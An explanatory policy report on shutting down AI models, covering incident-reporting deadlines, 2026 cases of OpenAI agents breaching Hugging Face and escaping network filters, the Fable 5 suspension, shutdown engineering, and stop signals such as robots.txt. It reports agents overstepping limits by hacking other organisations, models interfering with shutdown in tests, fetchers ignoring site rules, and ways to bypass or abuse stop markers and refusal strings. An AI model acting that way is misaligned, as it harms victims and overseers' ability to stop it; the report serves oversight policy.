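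Six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. It puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". Some delay in telling the public makes sense, because publishing details of a security hole before its owner has fixed it helps other attackers. But that doesn't justify delaying a report to the owner, or to a government that can keep the information private. The House draft would exempt companies' non-public reports from freedom-of-information laws, which would remove one excuse for not telling the government sooner.

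### The fifteen-day clock

Under the draft bill, a company must report within 15 days after it "becomes aware" of a covered incident. The bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach in July, but the breach shows how long a report could take. The attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. If the bill had been in force and had applied, the report would have been due on 4 August, 24 days after the attack began and two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

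The deadline could have fallen much earlier, depending on what "aware" means. The draft does not specify whose knowledge counts, or whether the company must recognise what it has seen as a covered incident. If the clock had started on 26 May, around the time the internal team saw agents reaching the internet, the report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the attack. If it had started with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

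The May activity may qualify as a covered incident more clearly than the July breach. It happened during training, and the bill excludes structured testing but does not mention training. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still pursuing the tasks it had set them, even if it disliked their methods.

Some other rules have much shorter deadlines. The last column below counts each deadline from 20 July for comparison, although not all of these rules would have applied to the breach.

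| Rule | Time limit | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 21 July |
| Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, first notice | 24 hours | 21 July |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 23 July |
| European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | 25 July |
| California's SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 4 August |
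| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | 4 August |

The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the version that New York's legislature passed in 2025, the reporting period could also begin once a developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. This makes it harder for a company to postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. In 2022, Congress similarly directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to require reports of serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure within 72 hours. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the same agency would write the rules under Lieu's bill.

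A company may not understand an incident within a day, but it can usually say that something has gone wrong. The British bill allows for this by requiring a brief first notice and a fuller one within 72 hours. The House draft requires one report and does not specify its contents. It also excuses "de minimis" violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, so a company that reported a week late might argue that it had not broken the law.

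Still, none of these deadlines would have produced a report before the attack ended on 13 July, because OpenAI did not learn of its role until a week later. A faster report would mainly have helped officials oversee the clean-up. OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a copy from the same family of models on 29 July, so officials told on 21 July could have checked that work as it happened. A report on 4 August would have arrived after the work was finished.

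### When outsiders notice first

Hugging Face detected the attack without being told of it by OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how language models that sort through the company's security records helped it do so. The company used further models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. By the time it published the disclosure, it had removed the attacker from its systems and reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its own notice five days later that Hugging Face had begun containing the attack before the two companies' teams made contact.

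So law enforcement knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI understood its own role. The Secretary could have started an investigation on that basis, since the draft does not limit the Secretary to evidence from the operator. But an order has to go to a particular company, and Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, or even whether the model ran on a company's servers or was an open-weight model that someone had downloaded.

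OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it later asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server. An office that collected technical evidence from both victims and operators might have made the connection sooner.

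Outside researchers can also alert a government before anyone is hurt. For example, Anthropic, quoted in Roll Call, explained that the June directive against its models came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers could test Fable 5 because it was available to customers. But only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so outside researchers could not find its faults first.

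Relying on victims to notice intrusions also has limits. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team and AI tools, but the Australian government never noticed the intrusion into its portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

### Evaluators inside the company

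For models that never leave the company, a government could rely less on the operator's word by having outsiders work inside the company. METR's investigation suggests how this might work. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, starting on 29 July. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts. They used these to establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have worked this out from its own servers.

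But OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could investigate, and it could remove any non-public information from their report except the scope and terms of the work. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

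OpenAI's own investigation was outside the researchers' scope, so they did not check when the company learned of the problem. A reporting deadline depends on that date. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs: the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. To enforce a reporting law, investigators would also need the company's alerts and the messages in which staff decided how to respond to them.

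The three researchers arrived more than two weeks after the attack had ended. An evaluator based permanently at OpenAI, with access to alerts, could have seen the 27 June alert as it came in. They might have made the same mistake as OpenAI's on-call team, but they would have had less reason to protect the test schedule. The evaluator would also need the right to call a government without the company's permission. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors for decades. These inspectors work for the regulator, so a plant's owner cannot edit what they report.

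A few resident evaluators could not read everything, however. METR's team had to hand much of its analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit. It might help if the operator's software automatically sent a time-stamped copy of every serious alert to an outside body, where nobody would have to read each one immediately. If a company later claimed that it had not learned of an incident until 20 July, officials could check whether its staff had received a relevant alert in June.

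This would not help if the operator had defined "serious" too narrowly or left the monitor off. Evaluators could look for both problems without reading thousands of transcripts, by checking which tests had monitors and sampling the alerts that staff had dismissed. If they had done this before the tests resumed on 7 July, they would have found that OpenAI was running its hacking tests without a chain-of-thought monitor.

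## How an operator stops a hosted model

After an operator learns of a problem or receives a shutdown order, it has to stop a service that may run in dozens of places. This takes seven steps, and the best sequence depends on the emergency. If an agent is breaking into other people's computers, revoking its passwords is more urgent than turning away new customers.

### The shutdown sequence

The quickest step is to refuse new requests. Engineers can do this without outside help by setting the routing software to return an error for any request for the model. But the setting usually applies to a name, and one set of weights can have several names. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so blocking only "Fable 5" would have left the same weights available as Mythos 5. Requests the servers have already accepted may also continue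 to run, including large batches that customers leave overnight. Employees may have a route to the model that bypasses the public one.

Next, the operator has to end sessions that are already running. Ordinary chats need little extra work, because each new message is a new request that the operator can refuse. An agent is harder to stop because a separate program keeps calling the model and carrying out its output. If that program runs on the operator's servers, the operator can kill it. If it runs on a customer's computer, the operator can only stop answering its requests, and the customer has to shut the program down.

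*Suspending Fable 5 access*, an unofficial blog post, describes how this worked in June. Existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error, and new ones would open on another model. This is convenient when the problem is one model's safeguards, but it could be dangerous if an agent is doing something harmful. A program that switches models automatically may give the new model all of the agent's notes and instructions, so the shipping firm's agent could keep breaking into port computers using a different model.

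Revoking credentials takes the most cooperation. An agent may hold passwords, keys and temporary passes for many services, and in general only the service that issued a credential can cancel it. The operator needs help from its customers, who need help from their own suppliers. Some temporary passes keep working until they expire, because the service that receives them checks only their expiry date and signature, not whether the issuer has cancelled them. Programs that the agent has already started on other machines may also keep running, and any accounts it has created that nobody knows about may stay active.

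The operator can then stop the serving processes, the programs that hold the weights in the chips' memory. Killing them one at a time achieves little, because data centres commonly use management software that restarts anything that crashes. Engineers have to set that software, at every site, to keep no copies running. They can easily miss copies that researchers are testing, or customised versions with different names, so both the research teams and the people who run the public service have to cooperate.

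Sealing the stored weights means keeping a copy for investigators while making it hard for anyone to load. The operator can encrypt the file, withdraw staff access and require two people to approve any use of the key. This only works if the security team also finds the unencrypted copies in backups and on the servers' own disks. If the operator holds the whole key, it can unseal the weights at any time. Giving part of the key to an outside body would prevent this, but the operator could still use any unsealed copy it had kept back.

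Cloud partners may need to do much of this work themselves. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon Web Services (AWS) told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. An operator should make such requests early, since its partners' staff have to read them and act. Companies that only relay users' requests to a model, such as software makers that build it into their products, matter less for the stop itself because their access fails once the operator and its cloud partners stop responding. Their main job is to tell users what has happened and, as the last step, move dependent services to a fallback.

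### What the Commerce Department ordered

The best public test of this sequence came when a US government directive of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone, although the directive didn't mention shutting anything down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it would need a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, wherever located. The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's report on the text, carried by Business Standard as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the restriction covered the company's own foreign employees but not its other models.

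Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal bases in the letter. One is a regulation (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) on exports that would serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

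Neither fits especially well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls unprecedented. Using a model over the internet also may not count as an export. The rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a user who types a question sees only the answer, not the weights. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because the same rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

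Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes a more generous view of the legal framework, which he considers at least plausible on its face. But he notes that in January the House passed a separate bill to bring remote access under export controls, because the controls had not traditionally covered it. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. An operator determined to keep its model running would therefore have had a respectable legal case.

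Officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model and failed, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 pm, citing a national security threat, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the written order set the 90-minute deadline, but the letter arrived almost three hours after the deadline given in the call had passed. Because Anthropic obeyed the order after refusing the request, its case is a better test of enforcement than that of a company that agreed with the government from the start.

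### Four hours and thirty-eight minutes

Outsiders can reconstruct much of that evening. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute until it stopped replying. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) recorded Anthropic's notice at 12:50 am on 13 June. This time is probably in Coordinated Universal Time, which would make it 8:50 pm the previous evening in Washington, because IsDown's time for the Amazon notice matches the one that Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) gives in Coordinated Universal Time. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) shows when Netlify, which routes its customers' requests to AI models, told those customers about the failure.

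| Eastern Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes by telephone | Axios, from an Anthropic source |
| 5:21 pm | The written order arrives | Anthropic |
| About 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces that it has suspended access | IsDown |
| 9:01 pm | Fable 5 still works in Anthropic's app and coding tool | Willison |
| 9:26 pm | AWS tells customers about Anthropic's request | Pingoru |
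| 9:58 pm | Fable 5 answers the script for the last time | Willison |
| 9:59 pm | The script receives an error | Willison |
| 13 June, 4:25 am | Netlify reports that requests are failing | Pingoru |

Fable 5 was therefore still answering at least one customer more than four and a half hours after the order arrived, and about an hour after Anthropic apparently announced the suspension. Anthropic may have announced it while the change was still spreading through its systems, but an inspector who relied on the announcement would have recorded the wrong shutdown time. Anthropic presumably spent some of the delay reading the letter and taking legal advice, so the technical work may have been much faster.

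Anthropic said the order took effect immediately, so any foreigner the company served during those hours arguably received an unlicensed export. There is no sign that the government objected. A shutdown order that set a deadline in hours would be fairer to the operator and easier to enforce.

Willison's script could detect that Anthropic was refusing his requests, but not whether it had unloaded the weights from its servers. Anthropic almost certainly had not unloaded every copy. During the suspension it trained a new filter for Fable 5, and researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's old and new safeguards, which would have been difficult without running the model. The order allowed Anthropic to keep running the model because it restricted only foreigners' access. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic could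 stop every copy.

### How the restriction ended

The government restored Mythos 5 before Fable 5. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. A list of organisations is much easier for an operator to apply than a rule about nationality. If the first order had included such a list, the companies that used Mythos 5 to defend their networks might never have lost access.

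Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. It had to re-enable access separately on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disabled Fable 5 in its product for 18 days and 19 hours.

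In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The company claims that in more than 99% of cases its new filter blocks the technique that had worried officials, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. But as Spencer Fane points out, the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

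This informality worried people who favour a shutdown power. Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced rival bills the following month, both signed a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking what evidence Commerce had relied on and what would persuade it to restore access. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. Skipping a review makes sense during an attack, but it is harder to defend for a restriction that lasted 18 days, since officials could have acted first and held the review in the first week.

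### The pauses that companies chose

In August and September, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Most of it was training or testing, which customers never see. Neither company withdrew a public model, as Anthropic had done in June.

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused for two weeks one kind of reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later, so the pause cannot have delayed it by much.

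Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) announced a narrower pause. The company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, stopped using its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Anthropic decided which environments were higher-risk, and training in the others could continue.

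OpenAI's September pause was much broader. After an agent in training got past a network filter, the company stopped that training run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it also said it would pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference with tool use means letting a model act through other software, for example by browsing the web. Plain text answers and less capable models seem to have fallen outside the pause. The wording leaves some doubt about whether training without tools could continue. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so that decision was also left to the company.

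The public evidence for all these pauses comes from the companies. Anyone with an account could check whether Fable 5 was available, but outsiders can't tell over the internet whether a training run has paused. An inspector would have needed access to the computing clusters, a list of every job on them, and OpenAI's definition of "most capable", since a company could keep a promise like this by reclassifying a model so that the promise no longer covered it.

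Both companies gave up valuable work during the pauses without a court order, so stopping is at least commercially possible. But a company willing to stop may not be able to find everything it needs to shut down, as OpenAI's slow clean-up after the Hugging Face breach showed.

Anthropic's behaviour in June is better evidence about operators that disagree with an order, but the company had strong reasons to comply. It faced criminal penalties and had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and any customer could have caught it disobeying. An operator secretly running a model for its own research would face much less risk of discovery, and we can't infer what it would do from the June order or the later pauses.

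### The cost of stopping and the value of a fallback

Withdrawing Fable 5 probably caused little disruption. Anthropic had released it on 9 June, three days before the order, so few customers could have built much that depended on it. Most also had an obvious substitute. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, but kept Anthropic's other models available. Willison received an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8.

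A shutdown meant to keep a model from attackers can also take it away from defenders, at least until officials approve exceptions. The short-lived Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity, work the government presumably wanted to protect, and Axios reports that losing the model weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

A model that a hospital has used for two years to sort urgent scans would be much harder to withdraw. The hospital's staff may have stopped sorting scans by hand, and other software may depend on the model's exact output format. The hospital needs a fallback that works within minutes. Depending on the task, this could be an earlier model, another company's model, ordinary software or enough trained people to do the work, though more slowly.

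An earlier model from the same operator is the easiest fallback because the account, contract and programming interface stay the same, but it shares many of the same weaknesses. On 23 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Anthropic reported elevated errors across several of its other models. The errors affected its app, API and programming tools, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). A customer that had moved from Fable 5 to another Claude model could have been disrupted twice in the same month. Critical infrastructure should therefore have at least one fallback from another operator.

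Switching to a different supplier takes preparation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected customers, recommends finding every tool that calls the suspended model, including those that reach it through an alias or an automatic routing rule. A company may also need to check any substitute against its own data-handling rules, its promises to customers and industry regulations. These checks could take longer than the emergency, so a hospital or power company should complete them in advance.

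The substitute may also lack capacity if a popular model is stopped and its users all switch within an hour. The operator can load an older model onto the stopped model's chips, but this takes time and may be impossible if investigators want the servers left untouched. Customers can find many problems with a fallback early by regularly sending it a small share of real work and comparing the results. This won't show whether the fallback can handle everybody at once, so the operator needs to test that separately.

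Contracts could make someone responsible for this work. Lawyers at Spencer Fane suggest that customers require suppliers to show they can provide a substitute. They note that an 18-day suspension is longer than the outages for which suppliers usually give credits, but shorter than those that allow a customer to cancel. But contracts will not protect patients who never signed them, so it would make sense for regulators of hospitals and power companies to require a tested fallback directly.

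Fallbacks also make a shutdown order more credible. If stopping a model would close emergency rooms, its operator has a strong argument for keeping it on, and an official may reasonably hesitate to sign the order. That argument is much weaker if hospitals can switch to a fallback in ten minutes.

### Keeping the switch away from the model

Some models have interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests, though it is unclear how far those results apply to ordinary use. An operator can build a switch that works without the model's cooperation, so it does not need to settle that question first.

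Administrators often stop a conventional program by asking it to save its work and exit, then killing it if it hasn't finished after a short wait. An agent that still has its passwords and internet connection could do a lot during that wait, so the operator should cut off both before the agent receives any notice, and save the records from outside the agent's environment. If the agent was halfway through moving money or changing a hospital's records, a person or a simple, separate program should complete or reverse the transaction.

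Operators increasingly use AI agents to manage their own computer systems, so the model might gain control of the switch by accident. An agent that can edit the routing software and has been told to keep the service running could restore a blocked model while trying to fix what looks like an outage, even if it has no wish to survive. The accounts that can start a stopped model should therefore belong to people, and the software that restarts failed servers should not have permission to override them.

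## Voluntary signals and pledges to stop

An operator can shut down its own servers, but people outside the company usually can't. Suppose a hospital finds an unfamiliar AI agent in its network and doesn't know who runs it, so it can't contact the operator. The hospital could still post a machine-readable marker asking any agent that finds it to stop. This marker is a voluntary signal. The hospital can publish it but can't make the agent or its operator read or obey it.

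Engineers have built signals like this for the web since the 1990s, and the record of those signals gives a fair idea of what a stop signal for AI could achieve.

### Robots.txt and the AI fetchers

A website can ask automated visitors to stay away from some of its pages by putting a text file called robots.txt at a standard address. The file names a visitor, or all of them, and lists the parts of the site to avoid. A crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, is supposed to read the file first. If it doesn't, the server still sends the pages unless the owner has blocked the crawler by some other means. The technical standard, the RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, states that its rules are "not a form of access authorization".

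Search engines had good reason to obey because they needed the goodwill of websites, and websites wanted the visitors that search engines sent. AI assistants send far fewer. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* (2026) reports one human visitor for every 179 visits by AI bots to European publishers. Site owners have responded by writing more rules. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor to robots.txt, restrictions on AI crawlers were almost unknown in April 2023, but a year later they covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites in the collections it discusses.

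Estimates of how often AI systems obey voluntary signals depend on how researchers measure it. TollBit (2025), a company that sells licences to publishers' content, counts requests in its customers' records. This report takes TollBit's latest figures from PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, set up two websites and logged every request from commercial AI assistants. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, gave six models a tool for fetching pages and asked them to scrape popular websites that prohibit scraping.

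| Source | What it measured | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TollBit | AI bots' requests to publishers, second quarter of 2025 | 13.26% went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier | TollBit sells an alternative to robots.txt |
| PPC Land, on TollBit's data | AI page fetchers on European sites, first half of 2026 | About 15% reached disallowed pages | Covers only bots that TollBit could identify |
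| Chen and colleagues | Requests to two test sites, September to November 2026 | Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt; OpenAI's and xAI's did not | The files allowed every visitor, so no fetcher broke a rule |
| Imperial and colleagues | Six models on 1,626 sites that prohibit scraping | Five models held back almost never, and Grok 11% of the time | 1,024 of the sites prohibit scraping only in their terms of service |

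TollBit's 2025 figure is a share of requests and its 2026 figure is a share of fetchers, so they can't be read as a steady trend. Reports on the months between also conflict. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* puts the share of ignored instructions in late 2025 at about 30%, while WIRED reported 13% for the fourth quarter. Still, disobedience seems to be common and to have grown since 2024.

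Some bots also disobey far more often than others. Three bots, including ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. Even a correctly written signal can therefore have no effect on the bot it names.

OpenAI's position is that robots.txt may not apply to a visit that a person has triggered (Search Engine Journal, 2026). Perplexity takes the same view of its fetcher, and according to Google's documentation, fetchers of this kind generally ignore the file. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect it. Both readings are defensible because the standard describes crawlers and doesn't mention fetches that a user requests. A stop signal addressed to "autonomous agents" would be open to the same dispute, since nearly every agent is working for somebody.

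In *ScrapeBench*, the researchers supplied the fetching tool, so the model itself decided whether to scrape a site. When the prompt included links to a site's rules, Claude Opus 4.6 held back on only 41.5% of the sites that prohibited scraping. Pasting the full text into the prompt raised this to 83.6%. Adding a warning about breach of contract and computer crime law brought most of the other models to about 60% or higher, but Alibaba's Qwen3 Max reached only 13.8%. The 180 people who did a similar task complied about as rarely as the models did, so the models may have learned to treat terms of service as people do.

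Claude scored best when the prompt told it to ignore the rules. It refused 99.7% of the time on sites that prohibited scraping, but also 98.5% of the time on sites that didn't. Imperial and colleagues suspect the wording triggered a safety mechanism. A model that reacts to suspicious phrases may appear to comply in a test even if the site owner's wishes had no effect on its response.

### Do Not Track and the evil bit

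In 2009, privacy researchers proposed Do Not Track, a signal from visitors to websites. A browser with the setting switched on added a short line to every request, asking the site not to track the user. The Federal Trade Commission endorsed the idea in 2010, and within a few years all the major browsers offered the setting.

The websites receiving the signal never agreed on what it meant. Privacy advocates thought that a site should stop collecting data about the user's browsing, while many advertisers thought it only had to stop showing targeted advertisements. In 2012, Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default setting didn't express the user's choice and that they would ignore it. California passed a law in 2013 that required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by disclosing that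 it ignored the signal.

Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for the web, closed its working group on the signal in January 2019, after more than seven years. Apple removed the setting from Safari the same year because trackers could use the signal to help recognise users, and Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025. By then the setting was arguably worse than useless, because users who switched it on could reasonably have believed that it protected them.

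The RFC Editor's *RFC 3514* (2003), an April Fools' joke published in the series of documents that contains the internet's technical standards, illustrates a different weakness. It assigned a meaning to an unused bit, the "evil bit", in the header of each packet of internet data. The bit would be 0 in harmless packets and 1 in packets used in an attack, so that a firewall could discard the attacks. The scheme depends on attackers labelling their own attacks, which they have no reason to do.

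Much of the web relies on self-reported labels. A fetcher, for example, identifies itself in a line called the User-Agent, which its operator can set to anything. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac and sent its requests from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks. They could attribute the requests to xAI only because they had put a unique tag in each web address they gave it. A website that told "AI agents" to stop would have no simple way to tell that this fetcher had continued. An agent's own statement that it is harmless, or that it has stopped, therefore deserves little confidence.

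### How Global Privacy Control gained force

Global Privacy Control (GPC), introduced in 2020, is technically almost identical to Do Not Track. The browser adds a line to each request telling the site that the user objects to the sale or sharing of their personal information. But California's privacy law already gave people a right to refuse this, so the signal had legal meaning from the start, and the state's rules require the businesses they cover to treat it as a valid refusal.

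California has enforced this repeatedly. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring GPC. In September 2025, the farm supply chain Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, the company had failed to process the signal, and its "Do Not Sell" link led to a form that didn't stop advertisers' tracking software from collecting data. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025) reports that regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint sweep that same month for businesses that ignored GPC.

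Penalties grew in 2026. Disney agreed to a $2.75 million settlement, one of the largest under California's privacy law, after an investigation of streaming services (Cooley, 2026). It had honoured the signal only on the device that sent it, even when the user was logged in to an account that Disney could recognise on other devices (Koley Jessen, *Lessons for Businesses From 2026's First California Privacy Enforcement Actions*). PlayOn, which sells tickets to school sports, paid $1.1 million for failings that included never configuring websites to recognise the signal (White & Case). Paul, Weiss (2026) counts more than $4.22 million in California privacy penalties for the first quarter.

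None of these cases was about GPC alone, so it's hard to say what penalty a company would face just for ignoring the signal. The penalties are also small. Disney's $2.75 million equals about fifteen minutes of its revenue. Still, a company that ignores GPC now risks an investigation and a public settlement, which is a greater risk than companies faced for ignoring Do Not Track. In August 2026, California's privacy agency voted unanimously to start making a rule that would name GPC as an example of a valid signal (Alston & Bird, 2026). A separate state law will require browsers to offer such a signal from January 2027.

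The legal duty made the largest difference, but it also needed somebody to hold responsible. GPC's recipient is usually an identifiable business with assets. Outsiders can also see many breaches. A regulator can switch the signal on, visit a website and see which advertising companies' software still loads. Bloomberg Government's *California Pushes Companies to Bolster Data Sharing Opt Outs* quotes a privacy officer who calls this "an easy check".

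The check is easy only for what happens in the browser. An investigator would have needed to log in on a second device to catch Disney's mistake, and nobody can tell from a browser whether a company later sells a copy of its customer database. Outsiders checking compliance with an AI stop signal would face the same limit as during the Fable 5 suspension, when they could see only that the public service had ended.

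### Stop markers for AI agents

Several groups have proposed files that would set rules for AI agents, as robots.txt does for crawlers. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that websites publish the permissions they give to agents. Existing files called llms.txt and ai.txt offer AI systems guidance about a site or state its owner's wishes, and the paper *terms.txt* describes such files as "declarations with nothing behind them". These rules cover the use of only one website, so an agent could obey them perfectly by leaving the site and continuing its work elsewhere.

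A true stop marker would tell the agent to end the whole task. There doesn't seem to be a widely adopted standard for one, or any published measurement of how many agents would obey it. The nearest evidence on uptake is PPC Land's report that 97% of llms.txt files received no requests from AI systems. Publishing a file takes little effort, so the number of sites that have one is weak evidence of its effect.

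A voluntary stop signal is more promising for agents that write software, because many of them already read a file called AGENTS.md in which a project's owner leaves instructions. The owner could add a line telling every agent to stop work. But this line could conflict with the model's task, and some of the models that Schlatter and colleagues tested did not follow instructions of this kind. A program outside the model could check the file and cut off the agent more reliably, but the operator could remove that program.

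Some models react to a particular piece of text. Anthropic's developer documentation includes a long test string that makes Claude refuse to continue, so that programmers can check how their software handles a refusal. In January 2026, the programmer Kyle Kingsbury reported in *Blocking Claude* that the string also worked when Claude read it in a web page or a file. He used it to keep Claude away from his writing, and a hospital could similarly place the string throughout its network.

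This would be a weak defence. The string is meant for Claude, and Anthropic could change it at any time. An operator could bypass it with one line of code that deletes the string from each page before the model sees it. The refusal also ends only the model's reply, so the agent's program could continue with a different model. Attackers could also hide the string in malware so that a security team's Claude-based tools refuse to examine it. Unless the recipient checks who issued a stop marker, anyone could use one to stop agents that people need.

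Even an agent that obeys the marker might not see it in time. Chen and colleagues found that AI services often answer from stored copies of web pages. After a page changed, OpenAI's service could keep using the old version for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic's and xAI's for a day or more. Anthropic's fetcher kept its copy of robots.txt for a little over an hour. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a page, and none of the services read text that appears only after a script runs, so a marker in the wrong place would never have reached the model.

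The web already has something close to a temporary stop signal, called Retry-After. An overloaded server can refuse a request and specify how long the client should wait before trying again. None of the fetchers waited. When the test server specified ten seconds, OpenAI's fetcher sent three or four requests for a single question, and xAI's sent between five and seven at overlapping times. Anthropic's sent one and gave up, as it did after most failures, so it put no further load on the server but wasn't following the instruction. The standard doesn't require clients to comply, but waiting ten seconds is a very small sacrifice, and obeying a stop signal would be a much larger one.

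### When 95% is not enough

Suppose 1,000 agents are running, 20 of them doing something dangerous, when somebody publishes a stop signal. If 950 of the agents complied, that would be a far higher rate than most of the models in *ScrapeBench* achieved.

Dangerous agents are probably less likely than the others to obey a stop signal. Some are dangerous because they are run by a criminal, who will have told them to ignore stop signals. Others are dangerous because they disregard instructions, including stop signals. If the 20 dangerous agents obeyed as often as the others, 19 would stop. If 15 carry on instead, the signal has stopped 95% of all agents but only 25% of the dangerous ones. It has also stopped 945 harmless agents, some of which may have been doing useful work, such as defending a network against the 15 dangerous agents still running.

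The signal would still narrow the search for dangerous agents, which made up 2% of the original 1,000 and make up 30% of the 50 that are left. This only helps if investigators can see which agents are still running and have some other way to stop them. In this example, 35 of the 50 are harmless agents that ignored the signal, perhaps because their software was out of date or was using an old copy of the page.

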